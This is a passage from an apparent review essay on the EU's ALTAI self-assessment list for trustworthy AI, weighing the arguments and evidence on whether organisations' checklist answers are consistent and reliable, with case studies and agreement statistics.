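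Participants disagreed about whether to score the results. Some wanted fairness to count towards a team's performance targets, because managers would otherwise spend the time on other work. One suggested a quarterly report that rated each product manager green, yellow or red. Others expected teams to game any numerical threshold, and one recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly concluded that their software was secure. The researchers sided with the second group. Their checklist has no pass marks, and its items are instructions to "scrutinize" or "define" something rather than yes-or-no questions. ALTAI's radar diagram would suit the quarterly report, but it would encourage the same gaming.

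The study is good evidence of why practitioners might want a list and what would discourage them from using one. It did not measure whether anyone built a fairer product, so it is weak evidence that lists work. Recruitment through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts may also have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

### The comparison with surgery

The evidence on checklists is much better in surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied the World Health Organization's 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. Teams went through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers compared patients treated before and after each hospital introduced it.

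In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before hospitals across the province adopted the checklists with three months after.

| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

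The falls in deaths and complications were statistically significant in the first study but not in the second. The Ontario study was still large enough to be informative, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.80 to 1.03 for deaths and 0.90 to 1.03 for complications. A moderate reduction in deaths remains possible, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fall in complications close to the 36% seen at the eight hospitals.

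One explanation is that each of the eight hospitals had not only the list but also a local leader, management support, staff training and information about its own weaknesses. In Ontario, hospitals adopted the list under a province-wide policy, and some teams may have read it out with little attention. *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance by Conducting an Audit* mentions later research that links better outcomes to consistent use of the list. The first study may also have overestimated the effect, since neither study assigned hospitals to the list at random.

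Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7% overall. At one hospital, however, the share barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps cannot account for that fall. Better communication could explain it, because the list also required team members to introduce themselves and discuss the risks of the operation, but so could chance or another change at the hospital.

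Even if surgical checklists do save lives, ALTAI is very different from them. One surgical item is that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. Everyone in the room can check this in seconds and agree on the answer. Whether a company has taken steps against "unfair bias" is a matter of judgement that depends on months of work by several departments. ALTAI also meets none of the three requirements for medical checklists given in a Harvard School of Public Health press release, *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, which are that they be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in practice.

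Some of ALTAI's questions do concern checkable facts, such as whether the system has a stop button, and the surgical list includes discussion as well as checks. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI than surgery or aviation. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and talked about risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

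Testing an AI checklist as Haynes and colleagues tested theirs would also be difficult. They aimed for 500 patients per hospital in each period to detect a 20% fall in complications. A hospital uses its checklist for every patient, but a software company uses ALTAI once or a few times per system and may release only four systems a year. A convincing study would need hundreds of systems from many companies and a common measure of the harm those systems do.

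### Strengths and weaknesses in ALTAI's design

Radclyffe and colleagues assessed ALTAI by examining its design. They consider it a large step forward because it moved the debate from abstract principles to the procedures organisations have in place. They also praise its breadth. They value the recommendations even more than the diagram, since organisations often do not know where to start.

Their praise for the scores is less convincing. They credit ALTAI with turning a subjective matter into an objective tool that produces a measurable result. But the organisation rates itself, so the scores are only as objective as its own judgements. A high score on the oversight axis, for example, may reflect only a manager's opinion that the company's oversight is good.

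The reviewers' criticisms are more persuasive, especially the one about risk. ALTAI takes no account of how much harm a system could do, so it applies the same standard to software that allocates aircraft seats as to software that helps fly the aircraft. The undisclosed weights add to the problem. If, for example, all questions counted equally, a provider that answered yes to nine out of ten on fairness would score 90%, whether it lacked an awareness course or any test of how the system treats older applicants.

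Another weakness is that the web tool does not include the separate assessment of fundamental rights. Private companies rarely carry out such assessments, so they may need more help with this step than with any other. An organisation can skip the assessment, or find a serious violation of rights, without affecting its score. Radclyffe and colleagues call this an urgent oversight.

They also object that ALTAI applies the same standard to start-ups and multinationals and does not show how either compares with its peers. A young company might get a low score that is reasonable for its size and then be reluctant to publish it. That reluctance matters less if organisations use ALTAI as its makers intended, since the results are private. Comparison with similar companies would still help a manager decide whether a middling transparency score justifies spending money.

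### Asking for evidence with each answer

Several researchers who support ALTAI want to build on it. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* treats it as a "procedural anchor" for medical AI. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues draw on their work with AI teams to recommend using it with additional tools, as the core of an ethical assessment.

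The most obvious addition is evidence. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that a yes-or-no answer is not enough, and that designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another. For health care, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* pairs ALTAI's requirements with documents that would support an answer. For example, the rules for escalating doubtful cases might support a claim about human oversight, and a red-team report might support a claim about robustness.

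In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) go further and borrow the "assurance case" from industries such as aviation. An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. Experts or regulators then check the evidence. Zhou and Chen demonstrate the approach on software that shortlists job applicants.

The provider of the ranking system might claim that older and younger applicants with equal qualifications have similar chances. It would support this claim with the number of applicants tested, the software version, each group's selection rate and its reason for considering the difference acceptable. A reader could then see that the ratio between the two selection rates is 0.91 for one provider and 0.45 for another. Answers to ALTAI's yes-or-no question would not show this difference.

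This makes self-assessment more informative but also more demanding. The employer with 80 staff could answer many of ALTAI's questions in a few days. To assemble an assurance case, it would need test results that only the provider has and someone who could judge their quality.

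## The case against treating self-assessment as evidence

Even in an assurance case, the provider chooses which test results to include and how to describe them. Critics of self-assessment therefore think outsiders should give its results little or no weight. They make four separate arguments, so a good reply to one does not answer the others. Most of these critics were writing about ethical guidelines in general, some before ALTAI existed, but their arguments also apply to a checklist based on such guidelines.

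### Those who answer gain from a good result

An answer is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the system were different. Take some invented figures. Half of all job-ranking systems treat older applicants fairly, and 95% of the providers of fair systems answer "yes" when asked whether theirs does. Let $q$ be the share of providers of unfair systems who also answer "yes". The chance that a system with a "yes" is fair is then

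$$P(\text{fair} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + q \times 0.5} = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + q}$$

If $q$ is 20%, the chance is 83%. If $q$ is 85%, it is 53%, hardly better than the 50% a buyer could have assumed without asking. A provider that wants to sell its system has a reason to answer "yes" either way, which pushes $q$ up. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when a manager gives the question to an optimistic colleague or counts a test that the team has only planned.

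AI developers and doctors both judge work from which they profit, but developers risk less by giving a false assurance. Mittelstadt (2019) compares AI development with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' best interests and can lose their licence for negligence. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duty is to their shareholders. A professional body such as the ACM can at most expel them, which does not stop them from writing software.

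The best-known accusation of self-interest concerns the European guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the expert group. In slides from March 2019, which the European Parliament published, he defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. When the guidelines appeared that April, he wrote a newspaper article calling them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

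Metzinger's main example was the treatment of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report his account. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and mentions "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

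Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, also blamed industry. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as industry representatives, including those from lobby associations. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he was not a neutral observer, because he had helped Metzinger write passages that the group left out.

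Some details support the opposite view. Bergmann himself came from a company, and two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the text kept its concerns about very intelligent or conscious machines. This fits Smuha's observation that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines. The guidelines also kept some subjects of the red lines, listing covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as critical concerns. In June 2019 the group called on the Commission to explore binding rules on such concerns. Still, an organisation can weigh a concern against other interests and go ahead, which a red line would have ruled out.

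A better defence of self-assessment is that ALTAI's results are private, so a team that fills it in for its own use has less reason to flatter itself. An unfavourable answer is also more credible than a favourable one because it goes against the provider's interest. With $q$ at 85%, 15% of the providers of unfair systems answer "no", compared with 5% of the others, so a "no" raises the chance that the system is unfair from 50% to 75%. A "no" is useful to the provider, but it helps a buyer only if the provider discloses it.

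### Principles that everyone can accept

Honest answers to the same checklist question can mean different things, because terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people interpret them in conflicting ways that lead to different requirements. Everyone can accept that AI should be fair because the statement does not settle any particular case. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and warned against mistaking a compromise on general wording for real agreement.

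The disagreement returns when developers have to build something. They turn the principle of fairness into a norm, for example that age should not affect a ranking, and then into a technical requirement, for example that older applicants' selection rate must be at least 90% of younger applicants' rate. Mittelstadt points out that agreement on the principle does not justify the norm or the requirement. Developers usually have to choose both without a common method. Suppose one provider compares selection rates, a second compares error rates and a third merely deletes applicants' dates of birth. All three can sincerely say that they have dealt with age bias.

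In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) goes further and calls such principles meaningless. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. He argues that a company can define a principle to suit a product it has already designed, then claim to follow the principle without changing anything. More recently, *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that software practitioners generally know the principles but have difficulty applying them, and that principles can conflict, with no indication of which should take precedence. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists now agree that focusing on high-level principles has been insufficient at best.

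Defenders of guidelines can answer that some vagueness is unavoidable. Equal error rates and equal approval rates can conflict, so no single definition of fairness suits every use. Guidelines can require an organisation to choose a definition, justify it and tell the people affected. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) adds that principles give developers a common vocabulary, and that medical ethics offers six conditions that any trade-off between principles should meet. However, it cautions that AI development differs from medicine in ways that may make principles less effective.

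Smuha reports that the expert group shared the worry about empty principles and wrote the assessment list to keep the guidelines from becoming a public relations exercise. Munn's remedies include audits and clear lines of responsibility, which the European guidelines also recommend, so his criticism applies more strongly to bare statements of principle than to a list of specific measures. But three providers can answer "yes" and mean three different things without a buyer being able to tell. A list therefore avoids the criticism only if each answer includes the definition the provider chose and the reasons for choosing it.

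### When the form becomes the goal

The 12 working days that six people might spend on ALTAI could instead be spent testing how the ranking system treats older applicants. Critics fear that organisations will complete the checklist and skip the test, especially if managers check only whether the form is complete. Mittelstadt cites research in which people followed codes of ethics to the letter, or as a "checklist", without thinking about the codes' purpose. Papademas and colleagues warn of a "check-box oriented mentality" if organisations rely on audits of finished systems and neglect ethics during design.

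Munn adds that money and expertise are limited, so work on principles takes both away from more effective projects. He also describes a council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019 to review whether its projects complied with its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project.

Voluntary commitments could similarly take the place of legislation. Mittelstadt argues that when companies commit themselves to ethical principles, policymakers have a reason not to pursue new laws. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports Metzinger's charge that large technology companies fund academic ethics research to prevent or postpone such laws. Klöver and Fanta describe a possible case within the expert group, which broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would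 be late. This gave the companies more time, whether or not anyone intended it.

Smuha replies that ethics and law are both necessary and neither is sufficient. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. The guidelines say they are not intended to replace or deter regulation, and Smuha presents them as a step towards a system of governance and a starting point for discussion. Smuha also thinks critics were wrong to blame the expert group for the guidelines' lack of binding force, since expert groups cannot make law.

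Later events support this reply in part. As incoming president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. Within that time, the Commission instead published a White Paper, in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the guidelines.

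Voluntary guidelines therefore did not prevent legislation. They may have delayed it, though nobody can know how quickly the EU would have acted without them. They may also have given legislators ideas. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found that acceptable risk, one of the proposal's central ideas, was absent from the White Paper but prominent in the guidelines.

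Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that suggests how companies could address the fear that paperwork will displace real work. In it, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Self-assessment checklists could also have an effect if managers acted on the answers.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

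Laux and colleagues think it is a mistake to define trustworthiness as acceptable risk. Under the proposed Act, the risks that remain in a high-risk system after safety measures must be "acceptable". The 2019 assessment list already had similar wording, in a question about whether developers could measure if their system was "making an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". This raises the problem of who decides what is acceptable.

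Suppose the ranking system wrongly rejects 200 of an employer's 20,000 applicants. If the employer has 100 vacancies and plenty of other good candidates, the mistakes barely affect it, and it may honestly call them acceptable, though the 200 people who lost their chance of an interview might disagree. The employer's answer accurately shows what it will tolerate, but is weak evidence that applicants should trust the system. Laux and colleagues note that the proposal left most of these judgements to developers, and that many developers of high-risk systems could choose internal checks over an outside auditor.

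They also object to treating trustworthiness as something a system either has or lacks on the day of its release. They think it depends on repeated checks, communication and accountability, and on both the technology and the institution that uses it. Metzinger, like some readers of the draft, thinks that only people can be trustworthy. He adds that a reliable system makes the misconduct of an untrustworthy company or government more effective. For example, software that an employer uses to screen out trade union members could be accurate, secure and well documented.

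Laux and colleagues also reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in public services. In a Japanese study of nursing care, more people trusted a care plan prepared with AI when they learned that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such assurances could increase trust even if the human has almost no influence on the result. It is uncertain how far this applies in Europe, because none of the 33 empirical papers they reviewed had EU citizens as participants.

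The best reply is that people need a shortcut because they cannot investigate every system they encounter. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the Act as a division of labour. A system's level of risk determines which signs of trustworthiness it needs, such as the CE marking (the European mark of conformity), and regulators oversee their use. Most airline passengers rely on a similar arrangement when they board a plane without checking its maintenance records.

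In *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, Solaiman (2025) notes criticism that the Act pays too little attention to the ethics and relationships on which trust depends, especially in health care. Laux and colleagues accept that the public needs intermediaries but want them to be impartial. The reply therefore reasonably defends a mark that someone else supervises, but it does little to justify a voluntary questionnaire that nobody checks.

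### Lists as prompts for reflection

A more modest defence answers all four arguments. ALTAI's makers disclaimed any guarantee, and failing as a measurement does not count against a checklist that is meant only to make people think. A packing list can stop a traveller from forgetting a passport, even though the ticked list does not prove that the passport was packed.

The defence that checklists make people think is sound, but anyone who makes it accepts the critics' main point, that a completed list proves little to outsiders. The defence also needs evidence that teams using checklists find or correct more faults than similar teams without them. ALTAI's design doesn't support this defence, because turning answers into scores and a diagram encourages people to read the result as a measurement.

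### Questions that evidence could settle

Supporters and critics of self-assessment disagree about whose idea of acceptable risk should count, and no experiment can decide that. But they also disagree about matters of fact, which researchers can investigate.

| Question | Finding that would favour self-assessment | Finding that would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do assessors agree? | Separate teams give mostly the same answers about the same system. | Answers depend heavily on who fills in the list. |
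| Do answers match systems? | Systems with better answers also do better in tests. | Good answers are as common for faulty systems as for sound ones. |
| Do outsiders find more? | Outside auditors mostly confirm what the organisation reported. | Auditors find serious faults that the organisation missed or left out. |
| Do legal duties help? | Voluntary assessments are as complete and accurate as compulsory ones. | Answers improve when the law requires them and someone can punish false ones. |

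## Whether self-assessment lists give consistent and accurate answers

Researchers can test whether a list gives consistent answers by asking several people to apply it to the same system and comparing the results. Accuracy is harder to study because somebody also has to measure the system. Most of the evidence therefore concerns consistency, and even that evidence is limited.

### Measuring agreement

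Suppose two assessors separately answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about a system that ranks job applicants. The table shows how many questions received each combination of answers.

| | Second assessor says yes | Second assessor says no |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor says yes | 10 | 3 |
| First assessor says no | 3 | 4 |

They agree on 14 questions out of 20, or 70%, but some of this agreement could be due to chance. Each assessor said yes to 13 questions, or 65%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to about 42% of the questions (0.65 × 0.65) and both say no to about 12% (0.35 × 0.35). Together that makes 54.5%, even if neither of them knew anything about the system. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

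$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.34$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.34 is "fair" agreement, and a value must be above 0.6 to count as "substantial".

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. If two assessors both say yes to 18 of 20 questions and each says no to a different one of the other two, they agree on 90% of the questions. But kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who say yes that often would agree about as much by chance. Kappa is also unstable in small samples. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven items on a four-point scale and agreed exactly on five. Their weighted kappa, which treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a larger one, was 0.74. Changing a single rating would have moved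 it by about 0.13, so the paper also reports the raw agreement.

Poor agreement between assessors limits how accurate their answers can be. In the invented example, the correlation between the two assessors' answers is also 0.34. If the assessors are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the correlation between either one's answers and the truth is the square root of 0.34, about 0.58. Even if they agreed on all 20 questions, their answers could still be wrong.

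### Four assessments of one system

The most direct test of ALTAI's consistency comes from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) studied software that recommends products on a Norwegian second-hand goods website. The software chooses products based on people's browsing, earlier purchases and demographic characteristics. The website's operator had bought it from a supplier.

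The three researchers acted as assessors themselves. One specialised in human–computer interaction, another in machine learning and the third in data protection. They first agreed on what belonged to the system, tried out one section of ALTAI separately and discussed the questions they had found unclear. Then each completed the whole list alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee at the company completed a fourth assessment together. The approximate scores for three of the seven requirements were:

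| Requirement | First researcher | Second researcher | Third researcher | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | 3 | below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Technical robustness and safety | low | 1.5 | low | 1 to 1.5 |

*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* explains that ALTAI's self-ratings run from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), so the transparency scores for this one recommender ranged from one end of the scale to the other. The assessors agreed most closely on technical robustness, which they all scored low. Tokas and colleagues conclude that inter-rater reliability was low. They did not calculate a kappa, which would have meant little with four assessments of one system.

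One cause was missing information. The researchers had no documentation of the model or its training data, and no results from tests of its accuracy, fairness or security. The company could not answer several questions about the recommender either. Its technical lead explained, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The researchers chose not to ask the supplier for its documents because they wanted to work under the conditions companies usually face when buying such software.

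The web tool made this worse because it has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. A cautious assessor who finds no evidence of a fairness test may answer no, while a more charitable one may assume the supplier ran one. Tokas and colleagues say the first researcher's low scores could reflect either a poor opinion of the system or great uncertainty. Anyone who saw only the diagram would probably assume the researcher had a poor opinion of the system.

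The assessors also had to make value judgements. With enough documents, they could in principle check most answers about technical robustness, but questions about fairness or the effect on society require a view of what is acceptable, and people may disagree about that even with all the facts. Better documentation would therefore remove only some of the variation in answers. The study cannot separate the effects of missing information, vague questions and differences in values.

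Self-interest does not explain the results well. The company gave itself about 4 for transparency and for privacy and data governance, but only 1 to 1.5 for the other five requirements. Most of those five scores were lower than the second researcher's. This fits the argument that organisations have less reason to inflate their scores when the results are private. However, the top score for transparency is hard to reconcile with the company's inability to answer questions about how its recommender worked.

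The researchers still found the exercise useful because it gave people with different expertise a shared understanding of the requirements and raised concerns they might otherwise have overlooked. The company, however, called the list thorough but "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, since many questions seemed meant for companies that develop their own algorithms. The tool's recommendations were mostly general, and one was to add a stop button, which suits a robot better than a shopping website. The tool also did not show which answers had led to its recommendations.

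This is a single case. The assessors knew little about the system, which was a bought-in component of a larger service, and ALTAI is less suited to systems of this kind. Tokas and colleagues make no claim about how consistent the answers would be with full documentation. The researchers also worked alone, whereas the expert group recommends a mixed team. Two such teams might agree more closely, but no published study seems to have compared two full teams' assessments of the same system.

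The partners in SHAPES, the project on technology for older people, called ALTAI "reliable" in a looser sense after using it on three of their pilots. One leader answered for each pilot and nobody repeated the assessment, so the partners could not have known whether a second person would have given the same answers.

### Which questions people agree on

Research on other rating tasks suggests that agreement depends largely on what the assessors have to judge. It tends to be high when they only need to identify what a document contains. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored published evaluations of AI models by how they covered various social impacts. Pairs of volunteers independently scored 390 items and gave exactly the same score on 85% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for changing pairs of raters, was 0.75 for reports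 that accompanied a model's release and 0.83 for later reports.

Agreement was lower when assessors had to judge how good a measure was. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two people made 30 ratings of the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They worked from identical, frozen copies of the evidence and gave the same score in 60% of cases. All but one of their disagreements were by one level, so the weighted kappa was between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the weights. They disagreed mainly when the documentation described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but they found no evidence that the software enforced it. They settled such cases by choosing the lower score.

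Many ALTAI answers would cause the same difficulty. An employer may say it has a procedure to stop recruiters from relying too much on the ranking. One assessor might give credit for the written procedure, while another might want proof that recruiters follow it. A rule like the security study's, which gives a measure without evidence the lower score, would make their answers more consistent.

People agree least about how likely or serious a harm is. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters per harm. Their average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI for mental health, and their alpha for its boundaries and ethical disclaimers was −0.203, meaning they disagreed more than they would have by chance.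 The experts seemed to understand the criteria, so the paper attributes the disagreement to conflicting views about what such AI should do.

Pooling several people's judgements helps, which is an argument for ALTAI's mixed teams. If one assessor's ratings have a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ assessors' independent ratings has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.34$, averaging the ratings of three assessors would give a reliability of about 0.61. But averaging helps little if the individual ratings are very unreliable. For the question on boundaries and disclaimers, averaging the mental-health experts' ratings raised reliability only from 0.087 to 0.223. In a real team, the members also influence one another, so a confident manager can outweigh two doubtful engineers.

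ALTAI contains questions of all these kinds. People who can see a system's logs should agree on whether it keeps any, but they may well disagree on whether its logging is "adequate". The score for a whole requirement combines answers to both kinds of question, so a reader cannot tell how much of the score depends on opinion.

These results suggest that ALTAI scores are too unreliable for comparing systems or setting a pass mark, at least when the assessors lack documentation. If the same recommender can score anything from 0 to 4 for transparency, a buyer should not choose one provider over another because it scored 3 rather than 2. Nobody has measured how consistent the scores are when an organisation assesses a well-documented system it built itself. They may be more consistent, although assessors would still have to make value judgements.

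### Who decides whether a question applies

ALTAI lets organisations skip questions that do not concern their system, so the result depends on who decides what is relevant. The Human Brain Project, a European research programme on neuroscience and computing, had to make such decisions on a large scale. It ran from 2013 to 2023, received more than €400 million from the EU and involved over 500 people. In January 2021, ethics reviewers asked the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Researchers in its ethics and society group adapted ALTAI into an online survey, sent it to all parts of the project and later published an analysis of 115 responses.

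The survey began with two screening questions. Of the 115 respondents, 75 said they did not work with AI. The remaining 40 then had to say whether their AI was "significant", meaning that it was designed to interact with people in a way that might affect them or society. Only 14 said it was, so the other 101 respondents never reached the questions about harm, bias or privacy.

Many of the 101 were probably right, since much of neuroscience involves no AI. But the ethics researchers found that respondents were unsure whether the definition of AI covered their work, and objected that individual scientists had to decide whether their own work needed ethical scrutiny. The published analysis mentions no independent check of these decisions. If one in ten was mistaken, about ten people with relevant systems answered none of the main questions, while 14 people answered them.

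Eight of the 14 said that their system could do damage if it failed or somebody misused it, and four said that its training data might be biased or lack diversity. But when asked what they had done about such risks, several said they were leaving them to other people or to a later date. One wrote that clinicians would review the results and make the final decision. Another had not made the system accessible to people with different abilities because it was "too far from an end-product to worry about these aspects". A third said that the team had not integrated ethics into its work at all, because it was training a neural network and saw no ethical concerns.

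Some of these answers are reasonable. A scientist who writes software for modelling the brain cannot know how a hospital might use it ten years later. But the hospital will know less than the scientist about where the data came from. If the scientist leaves the question of bias to the hospital, and the hospital assumes the scientist has dealt with it, nobody answers it. The Norwegian company was in a similar position to the hospital, because it was responsible for a system but the system's makers had the information.

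The ethics researchers acknowledged the limits of their study. They surveyed individuals instead of teams, changed some of ALTAI's wording and did not carry out the separate assessment of fundamental rights. Many respondents did not consider themselves AI researchers, and 14 people are too few to represent the field. The researchers still expect other projects to use ALTAI in much the same way, because the EU's research funding programme encourages applicants who work with AI to use it and because a list of questions is easy to send to individual experts.

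The researchers also saw benefits in the exercise. Respondents knew about some of the main ethical concerns and could describe how they tested their systems for accuracy, although they did not say how accurate a system needed to be. The researchers conclude that ALTAI can make people more aware of ethical problems, provided other procedures then deal with them. They criticise the list for offering little help in dealing with these problems.

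### Satisfying the list on paper

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, an existing prototype that detects pedestrians with a radar and a camera and brakes the car automatically. They invented a supplier, "Company X", that was developing SMIRK for a carmaker, and imagined four versions of the product. The simplest had learned only from simulated images, and the most advanced would keep learning while people drove the cars. Researchers from a university and a research institute drafted and refined the answers, and engineers from industry then reviewed them.

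The researchers concluded that Company X could comply with ALTAI. In their answers, the company trains its staff in fairness, tests its model for bias with a standard toolkit, encrypts its data and consults groups that represent wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children. They describe some of these measures in the present tense and others as plans. They expected most of the work to concern technical robustness and safety, and thought that appropriate safety and security certification "would be sufficient for ALTAI".

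The exercise worked well as a planning tool, which was one of its purposes. For example, the team saw that drivers would need a way to report privacy problems and bias, and that Company X could provide this only together with the carmaker. But the exercise also reveals a weakness in ALTAI as a measuring instrument. The team had identified braking for nonexistent pedestrians as the main hazard, because the car behind might crash into the braking car. Company X could give the same answers about its testing procedures whether SMIRK braked for no reason once in a million kilometres or once in a thousand.

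The company in the study was fictional and could not run out of money or miss a deadline, so the study cannot show how many real companies would claim measures they had not taken. It does show that a team can write satisfactory answers before the measures exist. The obvious remedy is to record separately what an organisation has done and what it plans to do. Borg and colleagues recommend different versions of ALTAI for different stages of development, which would make this easier.

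The team assessing SMIRK also had to decide which questions applied. They left accessibility to the carmaker, which designs the dashboard and warning signals. They set aside the entire section on societal and environmental well-being because they thought a braking aid would affect these only slightly and indirectly. A different team might have kept the section and asked how much electricity SMIRK would use, since its most advanced version would retrain a neural network in every car every night.

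### Careless and contradictory answers

A much larger collection of self-assessments comes from academic publishing. Authors who submit papers to EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, must answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each of 23 questions on a checklist about reproducibility, data, ethics and risks. The organisers published the checklists for all accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of them, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from a secondary track called Findings. They extracted the answers with software and found three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand.

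| Result | Main track | Findings track |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for a "no" that were empty or had at most ten words | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Checklists with at least one contradiction | 15.5% | 18.1% |

Authors who answer no to a question that applies to their paper are supposed to explain why. The main-track papers contained 2,074 cases that required an explanation. Jinnath and Zhao classified the explanations by counting words, which is a crude measure of quality. A long explanation may be evasive, while one of the paper's examples of an explanation, that the authors used materials under their original licence, is perfectly good with only eight words. Authors left 213 explanations blank, about one in ten, and these are less ambiguous.

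Contradictions are better evidence because they prove that an answer is wrong without anyone having to examine the paper. Authors who say they did not use or create any code, datasets or models, for example, should not also say that they documented them. In the main track, 281 of the 1,809 checklists contained at least one contradiction of this kind, so each had at least one false answer. The true number of checklists with false answers must be higher, because a wrong answer need not contradict another.

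The paper's abstract instead gives 6% as the share of all checklists that contained contradictions, and Jinnath and Zhao do not explain the difference. Their results for the two tracks imply a combined rate of about 17%. They support the main-track figure with a count for each section of the checklist, so the higher figures seem more credible.

Poor design was partly to blame. The form let authors answer follow-up questions after they had said the main question did not apply, and Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling those questions. The branching on ALTAI's website should prevent some contradictions, but it does not correct a wrong first answer. It makes the results look consistent, so the error is harder to notice.

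Most answers were "yes", and these are the ones a reader would want to rely on. Authors who answer yes must cite the section of their paper that supports the answer, but Jinnath and Zhao have not yet systematically checked whether the cited sections support the answers. They did notice that some authors who said they had discussed the risks of their work cited a section that covered only technical limitations. In 132 of the main-track checklists, the authors cited the same few sections so often that a reviewer would have had trouble checking the answers.

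Authors may also believe that answering "yes" improves their chances of acceptance. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to language-technology conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Careful researchers probably write better papers and can also truthfully answer "yes" more often, so this does not prove that reviewers reward the answers themselves. The same analysis found that some authors had given an identical answer to every question.

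These checklists cover research papers, not deployed systems, so the percentages do not carry over to ALTAI. A team that spends two days on ALTAI may be more careful than authors with a submission deadline that evening. But the authors seem to have known that their answers would be public, and anyone can compare those answers with the paper, whereas ALTAI users face no such comparison. The EMNLP results are therefore mainly a warning that people can give careless answers even when a checklist is compulsory and published.

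### Whether good scores go with good systems

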